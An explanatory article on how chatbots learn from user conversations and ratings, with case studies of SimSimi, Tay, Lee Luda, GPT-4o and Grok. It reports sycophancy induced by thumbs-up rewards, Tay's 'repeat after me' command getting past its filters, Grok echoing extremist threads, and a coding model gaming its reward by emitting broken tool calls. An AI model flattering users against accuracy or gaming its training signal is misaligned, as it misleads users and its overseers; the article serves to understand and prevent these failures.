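# Keeping chatbots from learning biased or misleading content from their users

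## What does it mean for a chatbot to learn from its users?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), programs that write text one small piece at a time by predicting what should come next. A model does most of its learning before release, from books, websites and examples that paid workers write. It can also keep changing after release, because the companies that run chatbots collect and use conversations and ratings from the public. Live learning is any lasting change in a chatbot's behaviour that comes from what users say or do after release.

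Users notice mistakes that developers miss. But they are sometimes wrong, prejudiced or out to make trouble, and a chatbot that learns from them can pick up all of this. Developers therefore put human supervisors and automatic filters between the public and the model. How well these safeguards work depends a good deal on how the chatbot learns.

### Weights, ratings and rewards

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine the model's answers. A fact such as the capital of Australia comes from many weights acting together, so nobody can look up a single weight and correct it. Changing the weights to correct one fact can also disturb others.

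Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In the simplest form, the training program takes a question with a good answer and adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the words of that answer more likely. Preference training makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Since people can't rate millions of answers, developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer. The reward model then scores answers that no person has read. If the raters repeatedly made the same mistake, the reward model will probably make it too.

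### Four things that people call learning

Online updating means changing the weights continuously as conversations arrive. Derehag (2026), in *Online Learning for LLMs*, gives the example of an assistant that updates itself after a user corrects an answer, so that the correction can affect the next reply. Derehag measured the time and memory this takes with a small model, changing only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can belong to a single user. Updating on the machine that was serving the user took about a third less time than sending the text to a separate training machine. But for answers of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), it raised the serving machine's peak memory use from about 3 to 16 gibibytes. Derehag left open whether such updates teach the right thing. There is little time to check, because any check has to happen between one message and the next.

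Batch updating means collecting conversations first, then training a new version on a selected set of them. Meta used this approach for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it put on a public website in 2022. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe the chatbot as continually learning, but explain in a footnote that they would train it in successive large batches, not online.

A model that learns in batches can still be updated several times a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company Cursor updates its coding assistant's weights as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor gathers billions of tokens from user interactions, turns users' reactions into scores, adjusts the weights and tests the result before release. For its code-completion model, Cursor reported needing only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version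 and collect the data for the next step. At that speed, people can read only a small fraction of the training data.

With stored memory, the program writes notes about the user and adds the relevant ones to the model's input in later conversations, without changing the model's weights. For example, when a BlenderBot 3 user mentioned that their cat was black, the system could save the line "I have a black cat." Memory and training are separate enough that Microsoft lets users of its Copilot chatbot opt out of training and still keep memory on. False information can reach every user if it is learned into the shared weights, but it usually affects only one person's chats if it is saved as a note.

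A chatbot can also use what a user says in the current conversation, which can look like live learning but isn't. After a user corrects it, the chatbot will often behave properly for the rest of the chat. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* that this adaptation is lost once the feedback is no longer in the chatbot's context, unless something saves it to memory or to the weights.

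Getting a fact into a model's weights is much harder than putting it in the conversation. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested small models on invented facts. Under lenient grading, the original model answered 4% of questions correctly without the fact and 91% with the fact in the prompt. They then wrote twenty facts into the weights, one after another. Under stricter grading, the model afterwards answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly when each fact had been taught as one repeated statement, and 46% when each had been taught through varied examples. So a user who believes they have taught a chatbot something has usually only seen it use a fact that was still in the conversation.

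### What users supply

The most direct signal is the user's own text, which a model can learn to imitate. Shuster and colleagues note that this works when both sides of a conversation play similar roles, as in LIGHT, a text-based fantasy game. It works poorly for an assistant, which would learn to make requests as its users do, such as asking for help writing an email, instead of fulfilling them.

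Explicit feedback is a deliberate rating, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each thumbs-down, BlenderBot 3 showed a short menu of reasons, including "Nonsensical / Incorrect" and "Rude / Inappropriate", and sometimes asked what it could have done better. Implicit feedback is a reaction from which developers infer whether the user was satisfied, such as thanking the chatbot, correcting it, or leaving. Cursor tracks whether the assistant's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user sends an annoyed follow-up.

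Turning a follow-up message into a change of weights takes some machinery. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do it by running the model twice over its own earlier answer, once as before and once with the user's next message added to the prompt. For each word of the answer they compute

log [ P(word, given the conversation and the follow-up) / P(word, given the conversation alone) ]

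and train the model to make words with a positive value more likely and words with a negative value less likely. In one of their examples, a user asks for a bare yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. The complaint makes the surplus words less probable on the second run. If a word's probability drops from 0.5 to 0.05, say, its value is about −2.3, and training pushes it down. The method needs no ratings and no reward model. It also has no step that checks whether the user is right. A user who wrongly "corrects" a true answer can push the true words down in just the same way, if the model goes along with the correction.

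A single message may also call for several different changes. Li and colleagues give the example of a user's reply that corrects a fact, sets a length limit, and asks for a kitchen analogy and an unrelated poem. The correction and the length limit apply to any good answer to the original question, the analogy suits only that occasion, and the poem has no bearing on whether the answer was good.

Developers train chatbots on user conversations, even though paid workers can write clean examples, mostly because real use looks different. Shuster and colleagues argue that the instructions given to paid workers determine what the data looks like, so it is unlikely to match what ordinary users want, which also changes over time. Conversations and feedback from ordinary users are known as organic data. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about coding assistants, noting that it is much easier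 to simulate the computer an assistant works on than the person using it. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* mentions colloquial phrases and local references as things the company's models can learn from Copilot conversations.

There is some evidence that the data is useful. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a model on 14,000 real conversations and raised its score on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 49.3% to 51.9%. This test measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's. The gain is modest, but it came from conversations that companies would often throw away.

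### One wrong answer, from click to release

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, and it correctly answers Canberra. The user insists that it's Sydney, the chatbot apologises and agrees, and the user clicks the thumbs-up. The developer now has a record of a false answer with a good rating. A batch system has six places to stop it.

The first is collection. If the user has switched training off, the conversation should stay out of the training pool, but rating it can bring it back in. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation that goes with a rating, even if the user has opted out. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, feedback from a user who has turned off activity saving can similarly include the last 24 hours of chats.

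A content filter is an automatic test that blocks, relabels or down-weights a sample before a model learns from it. A filter for abuse would let the Sydney conversation through because everyone in it is polite. An insult can often be recognized from its wording, but "Sydney is the capital of Australia" has to be checked against the facts to show that it's false. Misleading content includes falsehoods and also true statements presented in a way that creates a false belief. For example, "Sydney is a capital city" is true, since Sydney is the capital of New South Wales, but it would mislead this user if given as an answer.

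Precision and recall measure how well a filter works. In a set of 1,000 conversations, 20 of them bad, a filter might flag 25, of which 15 are bad. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are bad, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Its recall, the share of bad conversations that it flags, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The model still receives five bad conversations, and the filter discards ten good ones. Flagging more conversations usually raises recall and lowers precision. Precision also depends on how common bad conversations are. If only 4 of the 1,000 were bad, the same filter would catch about 3 and wrongly flag about 10, so its precision would fall to 23%.

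Developers have a third chance when they check the rating. They can have annotators, people paid to label messages or answers under written guidelines, judge whether the answer deserved its thumbs-up. Google's human reviewers judge whether Gemini's responses were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. A reviewer could make the Sydney record useful by writing a friendly reply that keeps Canberra as the answer. But Google's reviewers see only a subset of chats, which may not include this one.

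Weighting sets how much each remaining record counts in training. One wrong vote about Australia among thousands of right ones does little harm. Developers can also give some users less weight. Shuster and colleagues planned to do this for trolls, who give abusive or deliberately wrong input, but not for helpers, who give input in good faith. The Sydney user could be a troll or a helper, and the record would look the same. Deliberately supplying data or ratings to change what a model learns is called poisoning, but an honest mistake can teach the same falsehood.

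Weighting helps less when the error is common. If many users reward the chatbot for giving in on many subjects, the ratings contain a skew, a systematic error in data or ratings. Preference training can turn that skew into sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The model might then still name Canberra as Australia's capital when asked, but switch to Sydney when the user pushes back.

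Skew is different from bias, which is unfair or stereotyped treatment of a group of people. Skewed ratings can cause bias, for instance if raters regularly mark down answers that speak well of some minority. They can also cause problems unrelated to any group. Jackson and colleagues at first discarded examples in which their coding assistant made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). The model learned to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those discarded attempts never counted against it. The engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

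Developers can test a new version before releasing it. Cursor runs each one through a set of evaluations to look for regressions, and Shuster and colleagues planned to compare each BlenderBot snapshot with earlier ones. To expose the Sydney problem, a test has to ask for the capital of Australia, object to the right answer, and check whether the model changes it.

The output filter comes last and checks each reply before the user sees it. BlenderBot 3 had a safety classifier and a keyword list, and changed the subject if they flagged a reply. They looked for unsafe language, so a reply naming the wrong capital city would have passed. An output filter also doesn't change the model's weights, so a false answer the model has learned will still reach the user if the filter misses its phrasing.

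Stored memory lets a chatbot learn from a user without a training run or new release. If the chatbot saves a note that Australia's capital is Sydney, the note can shape that user's next chat.

### Whose chats go into training

For *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues read the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumer chats by default. For Amazon, they relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot because the written policies didn't cover this. The companies typically exclude business customers' chats unless those customers opt in.

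The choice that consumers get varies:

- OpenAI, in a policy updated in March 2026, trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out.
- Google ties training to a setting called Keep Activity, and doesn't train on temporary chats. Its notice, updated in June 2026, adds that the settings don't control its use of chats to create anonymised data for improving its services.
- Anthropic used to train on Claude chats only if users switched this on. It moved to an opt-out in 2025, as Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded. Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and 30 days if not.
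- Microsoft offers an opt-out for Copilot.
- Meta gives the least choice. PolitiFact reported in November 2025 that people in the United States who use its chatbot cannot opt out. In the European Union, Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced training on conversations with Meta AI and offered a right to object, though it worded that right as covering "public data".

At OpenAI and Microsoft, opting out applies to new conversations, so it doesn't undo what a model has already learned from old ones. Jennifer King, who led the study of the six companies, said in ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that outsiders don't really know what data the companies remove before training or how they try to clean it.

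## What went wrong when chatbots learned from the public?

Outsiders learn most about how companies handle users' input when something goes wrong, because the developer then has to explain itself or a regulator investigates. Five failures between 2012 and 2025 are documented well enough to compare. Malicious teaching by users explains the oldest case, SimSimi, quite well but the others much less well, although it was the popular explanation for most of the five.

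### Replies that users wrote themselves

SimSimi, a South Korean chat app launched in 2002, takes its replies from a database of question-and-answer pairs. According to *Chatbots' Empathetic Conversations and Responses*, a study of how people talk to chatbots about depression, SimSimi asks the user what the answer should be if it can't find a suitable reply. It then adds the user's answer to the main database, which held more than 115 million pairs at the time of the study. The Next Web's *This obscure Korean bot has quietly turned into a swearing machine* (2016) reported that SimSimi learned only from what users typed into a teaching form, not from ordinary chat.

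If a user had taught SimSimi that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it could have given that answer to anyone who asked, because all its users shared one memory. But a bad question-and-answer pair is a line of text that the developer can find and delete.

SimSimi became a craze in Thailand in early 2012. It had no Thai replies at first, so early Thai users supplied them, and Fierce Network's *Thai chatbot opens defamation debate* describes these users as all too eager to teach it profanity and politics. Parents complained to the Ministry of Culture, and politicians objected to insults about a former prime minister. The Nation's *Libel warning over sharp-tongued chat robot* reported the information minister's warning that people who posted libellous SimSimi replies online could face prosecution, even if the program had generated them. The head of an association of Thai language teachers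 worried that the bot would memorise wrong words and make it harder for users to recognise correct Thai.

PRI (2012) reported that SimSimi's developer first agreed to accept a list of Thai curse words and erase them. When PRI's reporter tried to provoke the app into swearing, it replied with a weeping emoticon. A word list can remove swearing, but it does little about insults made up of ordinary words. The developer eventually withdrew Thai altogether, and SimSimi answered every Thai sentence with "I have no response". Fierce Network found that users who asked in English about the prime minister at the time or her brother still got insults.

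The same problem recurred in other countries. In Ireland in 2017, a small group could attach abuse to a named person, and the service then stopped responding there (The Journal, 2017). In Brazil, where the app was popular with children, people accused it in 2018 of sending sexual language, bullying and death threats. The developer suspended it there that April and called the suspension inevitable.

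SimSimi's developer did too little to review what users taught the chatbot before it reached other users, and has since added some review. On the App Store's *SimSimi* page, the developer mentions a content policy, a way to report replies, and measures against the accounts that taught them. However, users can only report a bad reply after someone has received it. The developer also explains there that messages like "I'm watching you" were taught by somebody to embarrass people, and concedes that it can't guarantee perfect safety. Brazil's store now lists the app for adults only.

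### What Tay repeated and what it learned

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that wrote like a 19-year-old American, on Twitter and two messaging services on 23 March 2016. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* quotes an interview from before the launch in which Microsoft researcher Kati London said, "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets." Within 16 hours, Tay had sent more than 96,000 tweets, including a call for genocide, and Microsoft took it offline.

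Only some of Tay's tweets support the usual account that trolls taught it to be racist. The most careful outside analysis is on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). *Repeat After Me*, by flyingpenguin, identifies the blog's author as Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science. Thomas compared Tay's tweets with threads on 4chan, an anonymous message board where many of the trolls gathered. The first thread began at 11:00, and for nearly six hours its users baited Tay more or less at random, with little effect. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat whatever text came after "repeat after me", and five minutes later somebody posted instructions on 4chan.

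A bot has learned a sentence only if the sentence changes what it writes later, so repeating it on command isn't enough. Thomas searched for cases where Tay had reused the trolls' text and found no evidence of any, then updated the post to retract the original claim that Tay had absorbed their phrases and was remixing them. Trolls had instead spread screenshots of tweets in which Tay repeated text on request, and a screenshot can leave out the request.

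Asking Tay to "repeat after me" also got around the protections it had. Microsoft employees told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity. In an exchange the outlet reproduced, a user tried to provoke an antisemitic remark, and Tay declined to comment on such issues. The user then tried "repeat after me". Whatever made Tay decline the first time evidently didn't apply to text that a user dictated.

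Some of Tay's offensive tweets did not simply repeat what users had written. According to The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016), when someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas thought the program had assembled this sentence from a large body of text and combined related words incorrectly. The text could have come from that day's users or from data that Microsoft gathered before the launch, but it is impossible to tell which from the tweet.

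Tay's replies about Gamergate, an online campaign that targeted women in the video-game world, changed during the day. Tay first seemed to tell a user that it supported the campaign. Later it gave several people almost the same reply, that Gamergate "sux" and that all genders are equal. The Washington Post took this as a sign that Microsoft's staff had stepped in. The replies were so uniform that they look like a rule somebody wrote by hand rather than something Tay learned, and Thomas thought so too.

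Microsoft disclosed little that helps separate these possibilities. At the launch, it said that it had anonymised the public data used to train Tay and that Tay would record conversations to tailor its replies to particular people, according to Fortune (2016). The blogger Hobson wrote that, according to the company, its team had cleaned and filtered this data, and staff including improvisational comedians had written some of the material. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) reported Microsoft's first comment when the trouble began: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate".

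Two days after launching Tay, Microsoft published an apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). In it, Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack" on a vulnerability and admitted a "critical oversight", but didn't say what the vulnerability was. The apology also doesn't explain whether users' messages changed Tay's weights or were added to a store of phrases, how soon they could affect its replies, or whether any filter checked them first.

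Others have filled this gap with conflicting accounts. ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the research organisation MITRE, lists Tay as a case of poisoning. In the copy at PromptRiskDB, the record describes users' messages as training data that trolls skewed with "repeat after me". Flyingpenguin argues that the command was a leftover rule from ALICE, an older open-source chatbot, and had nothing to do with learning. Thomas's evidence favours Flyingpenguin's account for the worst tweets, because they follow the command so closely. But Thomas had no access to Tay's code and couldn't rule out that the bot was also learning from its users. How much Tay learned that day is still unknown.

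Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, considered four obvious repairs in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot*. Microsoft could have given Tay a list of forbidden terms, stopped it from learning from a single user, kept newly learned material out of its public tweets, or had a person moderate its posts. If the worst tweets were echoes, limits on learning would not have stopped them. A list of terms or a moderator would have stopped many, as would removing the command that made Tay repeat users' words. Hammond thought all four repairs missed the root of the problem, which was that Tay did not understand what it was saying. He wanted a bot that knew just enough to notice when a user was playing with it, and that would name the source of any newly learned "fact" it used in public.

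Microsoft had reason to feel safe, because it had run user studies and stress tests and its similar chatbot XiaoIce was talking to some 40 million people in China. But Microsoft described the stress tests as aiming to make talking to Tay a positive experience, and a bot's good behaviour with one group of users reveals little about how it will behave with a more hostile group. Microsoft deleted the worst tweets and apologised. A week later it accidentally put Tay back online during testing. Tay tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, got stuck repeating one sentence several times a second, and went offline again. Microsoft released a successor, Zo, that December.

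A much smaller case than Tay is a better example of a bot learning racism from a user. Thomas quotes a hobbyist whose chatbot became "casually racist" a day or two after it went live. The hobbyist used the logs to trace the change to one particularly vitriolic person, then left the bot running to see whether it would recover. After a few months of conversation with other people, it was much less racist but still said something offensive from time to time. This is only an anecdote from a web forum, but the owner could read the logs, which nobody outside Microsoft could do for Tay.

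### Private messages in Lee Luda

Lee Luda, also spelled Iruda, was a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in less than a month, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. In early January 2021, people complained that it used racist, homophobic and ableist language. It also gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers, Kim (2021) reported in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data*.

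Those details belonged to real people. Scatter Lab, the startup behind Luda, also ran two apps, Science of Love and Text At, that analysed the feelings in people's conversations. Science of Love users, for instance, submitted chats from the messaging service KakaoTalk and received dating advice. Scatter Lab then used about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages from some 600,000 people to develop and run Luda, according to a Yonhap news report in the AI Incident Database. About 200,000 of those people were children under 14, Verdict reported, and training data containing names ended up on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

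People wrote these messages to partners and friends, not to attack Luda, and had never agreed to teach a chatbot. Most of this learning happened before Luda's release and drew on another product's users, so it was not live learning in the strict sense. But the case shows that when a company takes organic data in bulk, the data can contain prejudices, bank details and other things people would write only in private.

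The leaked personal details almost certainly came from the messages. The source of the prejudiced replies is less clear, because the regulator investigated how Scatter Lab had handled personal data, not why its chatbot was offensive. On 28 April 2021 the Personal Information Protection Commission found eight violations of the data protection law and ordered the company to pay 103.3 million won (about $92,900). The penalty, a surcharge of 55.5 million won and a fine of 47.8 million, was for these violations and not for bias. It was the first time South Korea had penalised an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal information.

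Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* reported that Scatter Lab had already decided in January to discard Luda's database and conversation model once the investigations ended. This was drastic, but nobody can simply delete one person's address from a model's weights. The dispute over consent went on for years. In June 2025 a Seoul court awarded plaintiffs up to 400,000 won each, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. It rejected the company's arguments that it had adequately disguised people's identities and that the training counted as scientific research. The case then went to appeal.

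Scatter Lab could have stopped the problem when it collected the messages, by asking people plainly whether it could train a chatbot on their messages. If they had agreed, it would still have needed to remove names and account numbers before training. It would also have needed to filter abusive language separately, because messages shared with consent can still be prejudiced.

### Thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o

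In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that led it to flatter users. According to OpenAI's review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The suspected cause was ordinary users, not trolls, clicking thumbs-up on answers they liked.

According to the review, OpenAI combines several reward signals in the preference training for such an update. Some measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The weight given to each signal helps determine how the finished model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

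A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 points and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If only the main signal counts, the honest answer wins. If the thumbs signal makes up 40% of the total, the scores are

honest: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64

flattering: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66

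and training now favours flattery. With these numbers the switch comes when the thumbs signal passes 37.5% of the total. Neither signal has to change for this to happen, and every individual rating can be sincere. Users do sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one.

OpenAI blamed other changes as well as the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. OpenAI found that a user's stored memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. This was an early assessment, and the review reports no experiment in which engineers removed one change at a time. The ratings are a plausible main cause, but without such an experiment we don't know how much they contributed.

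The update had passed most of its checks before release. Automatic tests on fixed sets of questions, which OpenAI calls offline evaluations, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new model and OpenAI compared their reactions with other users'. The A/B test suggested that people liked the new model, and OpenAI took this as a reason to release it. But the reactions included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used in the new reward. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a test that counts those ratings.

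Some of the expert testers who talk to each new OpenAI model had said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They hadn't named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. So the company had to weigh good metrics against a few testers' unease, and it made what the review calls "the wrong call" by relying on the metrics.

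The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see problems with the model's behavior. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Batch updating was an advantage here because OpenAI had an earlier model to go back to.

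OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to its testers' impressions, to try some models first with volunteers, and to announce even small updates. The last promise addresses OpenAI's mistake of not proactively telling users about a change it had expected to be subtle.

### Grok and the posts it was answering

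On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies, much as Tay had. In a statement on X four days later, xAI gave a cause unrelated to training. It said that an update to the software around the language model, not the model itself, had activated outdated code for about 16 hours. During that time, Grok had instructions to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct. According to xAI, this led Grok to follow the views it found in a thread, including extremist ones.

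By xAI's account, the posts affected Grok only while it was processing them, so it wasn't learning live and filtering its training data would have made no difference. xAI could have caught the fault by testing the new instructions on hostile threads before using them. The company removed the outdated code and said it would publish the new instructions. This explanation is xAI's own, but it is much more specific than Microsoft's explanation for Tay.

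| Case | How the public's input reached the replies | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| SimSimi, 2012–2018 | Users taught replies to a shared database | Review of each new reply before strangers could receive it |
| Tay, 2016 | Users dictated text through "repeat after me"; the extent of any learning is unknown | A filter on dictated text, or removal of the command |
| Lee Luda, 2021 | Scatter Lab trained the model on private messages from other apps | Clear consent, and removal of personal details and abuse before training |
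| GPT-4o, April 2025 | OpenAI used thumbs ratings as a reward in training | A sycophancy test that could block the release |
| Grok, July 2025 | The model read posts under instructions to match their tone | A trial of the new instructions on hostile threads |

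## Why does learning from users absorb falsehood and prejudice?

A chatbot can pick up falsehood and prejudice from users who mean no harm, as the GPT-4o update suggested. The usual training signals are users' messages and ratings, which show what people write and like but don't measure truth or fairness.

### Imitating what users write

The simplest way to train on users' messages is to teach the model to predict them. Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible for a text of T words:

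loss = −[ log P(word 1) + log P(word 2 | word 1) + … + log P(word T | words 1 to T−1) ]

Each P is the probability the model gave to the word the user wrote, given the words before it. The more probable the model makes those words, the lower the loss. The formula has no term for whether the sentence is true or fair to the people it describes.

Training can penalise a model for giving the right answer. Suppose that 100 messages contain the words "the capital of Australia is", and that 70 of them continue with "Canberra" and 30 with "Sydney". A model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 has an average loss of 1.39 on the next word. A model that gives them 0.70 and 0.30 has a loss of 0.61, so training moves the weights towards those of the second model. The model learns stereotypes in the same way. If users who mention some minority often mention crime in the same sentence,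 the model learns that a mention of one makes a mention of the other more likely.

A capable model can use the rest of the conversation to predict which users will make which mistakes. It might then correctly name Australia's capital for most people but repeat "Sydney" to someone who seems to believe that answer. This is a kind of sycophancy, and it can develop without ratings. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found some sycophancy in Anthropic's Claude 2 at the start of its training on rewards. They concluded that the earlier training on text had probably contributed.

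### Rewarding what users like

Ratings seem to offer a remedy, because users can mark a false answer down. But they first have to know that it is false.

Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot whether antibiotics will cure their cold. Antibiotics won't, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics don't work on viruses. People who know this have little reason to ask, so let's say 80 of the 100 believe antibiotics will help. The table gives invented figures for the share of each group that would click thumbs-up.

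| Answer | 80 believers | 20 others | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: antibiotics won't help | 40% | 90% | 50% |
| Wrong but agreeable: they should help | 90% | 10% | 74% |

The wrong answer wins easily, even though every rater is sincere. With these figures, it wins whenever believers make up more than about 62% of raters, and preference training on these ratings would make it more common.

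Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which paid workers chose the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to predict the workers' choices from these labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors that an answer would be chosen. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthful answers also had an advantage.

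They also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer won 45% of the time. The researchers had picked each agreeable answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, so ordinary flattery would probably win less often.

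Newer work from Meta suggests that the general preference for agreeable answers is weak. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how much each answer validated the user's claims. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 points in HH-RLHF and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes between two models' answers. The difference was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three.

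The gap was also often large when the user was right and the chatbot should agree. Agreement is a problem when the user is wrong. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answers. Of the three datasets, only Chatbot Arena was rated by ordinary users, so its figure matters most for live learning. But it was also the largest of the many gaps the researchers compared, so it may be partly due to chance. The researchers didn't train a model on any of these ratings, but they warn that a dataset full of correct claims could teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward.

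*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people judging replies to their own problems rated sycophantic replies about 0.4 points higher in quality than other replies, and trusted the AI more. They also said they were more likely to use it again, by 0.5 points. But they became more convinced that they had been in the right, by about 1.1 points, and less willing to repair the relationship in question. A thumbs-up would reflect the higher quality rating but not the reduced willingness to repair the relationship.

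*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic classifier to analyse more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated. Interactions that risked distorting the user's beliefs about reality had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. In some of these, Claude had confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. Severe risk of this kind was rare, occurring in fewer than one in a thousand conversations in a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary ones. The comparison also can't show that users were rewarding the distortion itself, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a franker one.

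### How training enlarges a small preference

Even a modest preference for agreement can change a model's behaviour a lot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this happens in an idealised form of preference training. The mathematics is easiest to follow if every agreeable answer to a question earns the same reward and every correction earns the same reward. Then

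odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(βg)

The odds are the chance that the model agrees with the user divided by the chance that it corrects them. The gap g is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting, and β measures how strongly training favours higher rewards. If the model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, its odds are 0.25. With βg equal to 1, training raises the odds to 0.68, so the model then agrees 40% of the time. A negative gap would make it agree less. If the model hardly ever agreed with the claim beforehand, training changes little, whether the gap is positive or negative.

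Shapira and colleagues then tested whether publicly available reward models score agreement with a user's wrong belief above correction. They took factual questions, added a wrong belief to each, and generated 64 agreeable answers and 64 corrections. The agreeable answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several answers, the model agreed more often on these questions and less often on the rest. Training on ratings can therefore correct many errors while strengthening others, and an average over all questions may hide the errors it strengthens.

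Results from full training runs are mixed too. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy increased as Claude 2 was trained on rewards. But when they used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, two of the three forms they measured decreased. They also had the reward model and an oracle, a judge given the true answer, each pick from 4,096 answers written by a deliberately sycophantic model. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model helped much less than the oracle. Its picks were still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for the oracle's.

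### Who rates, and what they ask

Developers never see most users' opinions. In *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues studied 11,000 real conversations in which people asked chatbots about health. Users reacted positively in only 1.23% of them and negatively in 1.99%. These figures cover written reactions, not clicks, but they show how little feedback an ordinary conversation may contain.

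A minority of users can outweigh the majority if they rate answers more often. Say that 1,000 people receive a flattering wrong answer, and 300 like it while 700 don't. If 5% of the first group and 1% of the second rate it, the developer gets 15 thumbs-up and 7 thumbs-down. About 68% of the ratings are positive, though only 30% of readers liked the answer. The skew could also run the other way, and in the health conversations complaints were more common than praise. A developer who has only the ratings can't tell which group is overrepresented.

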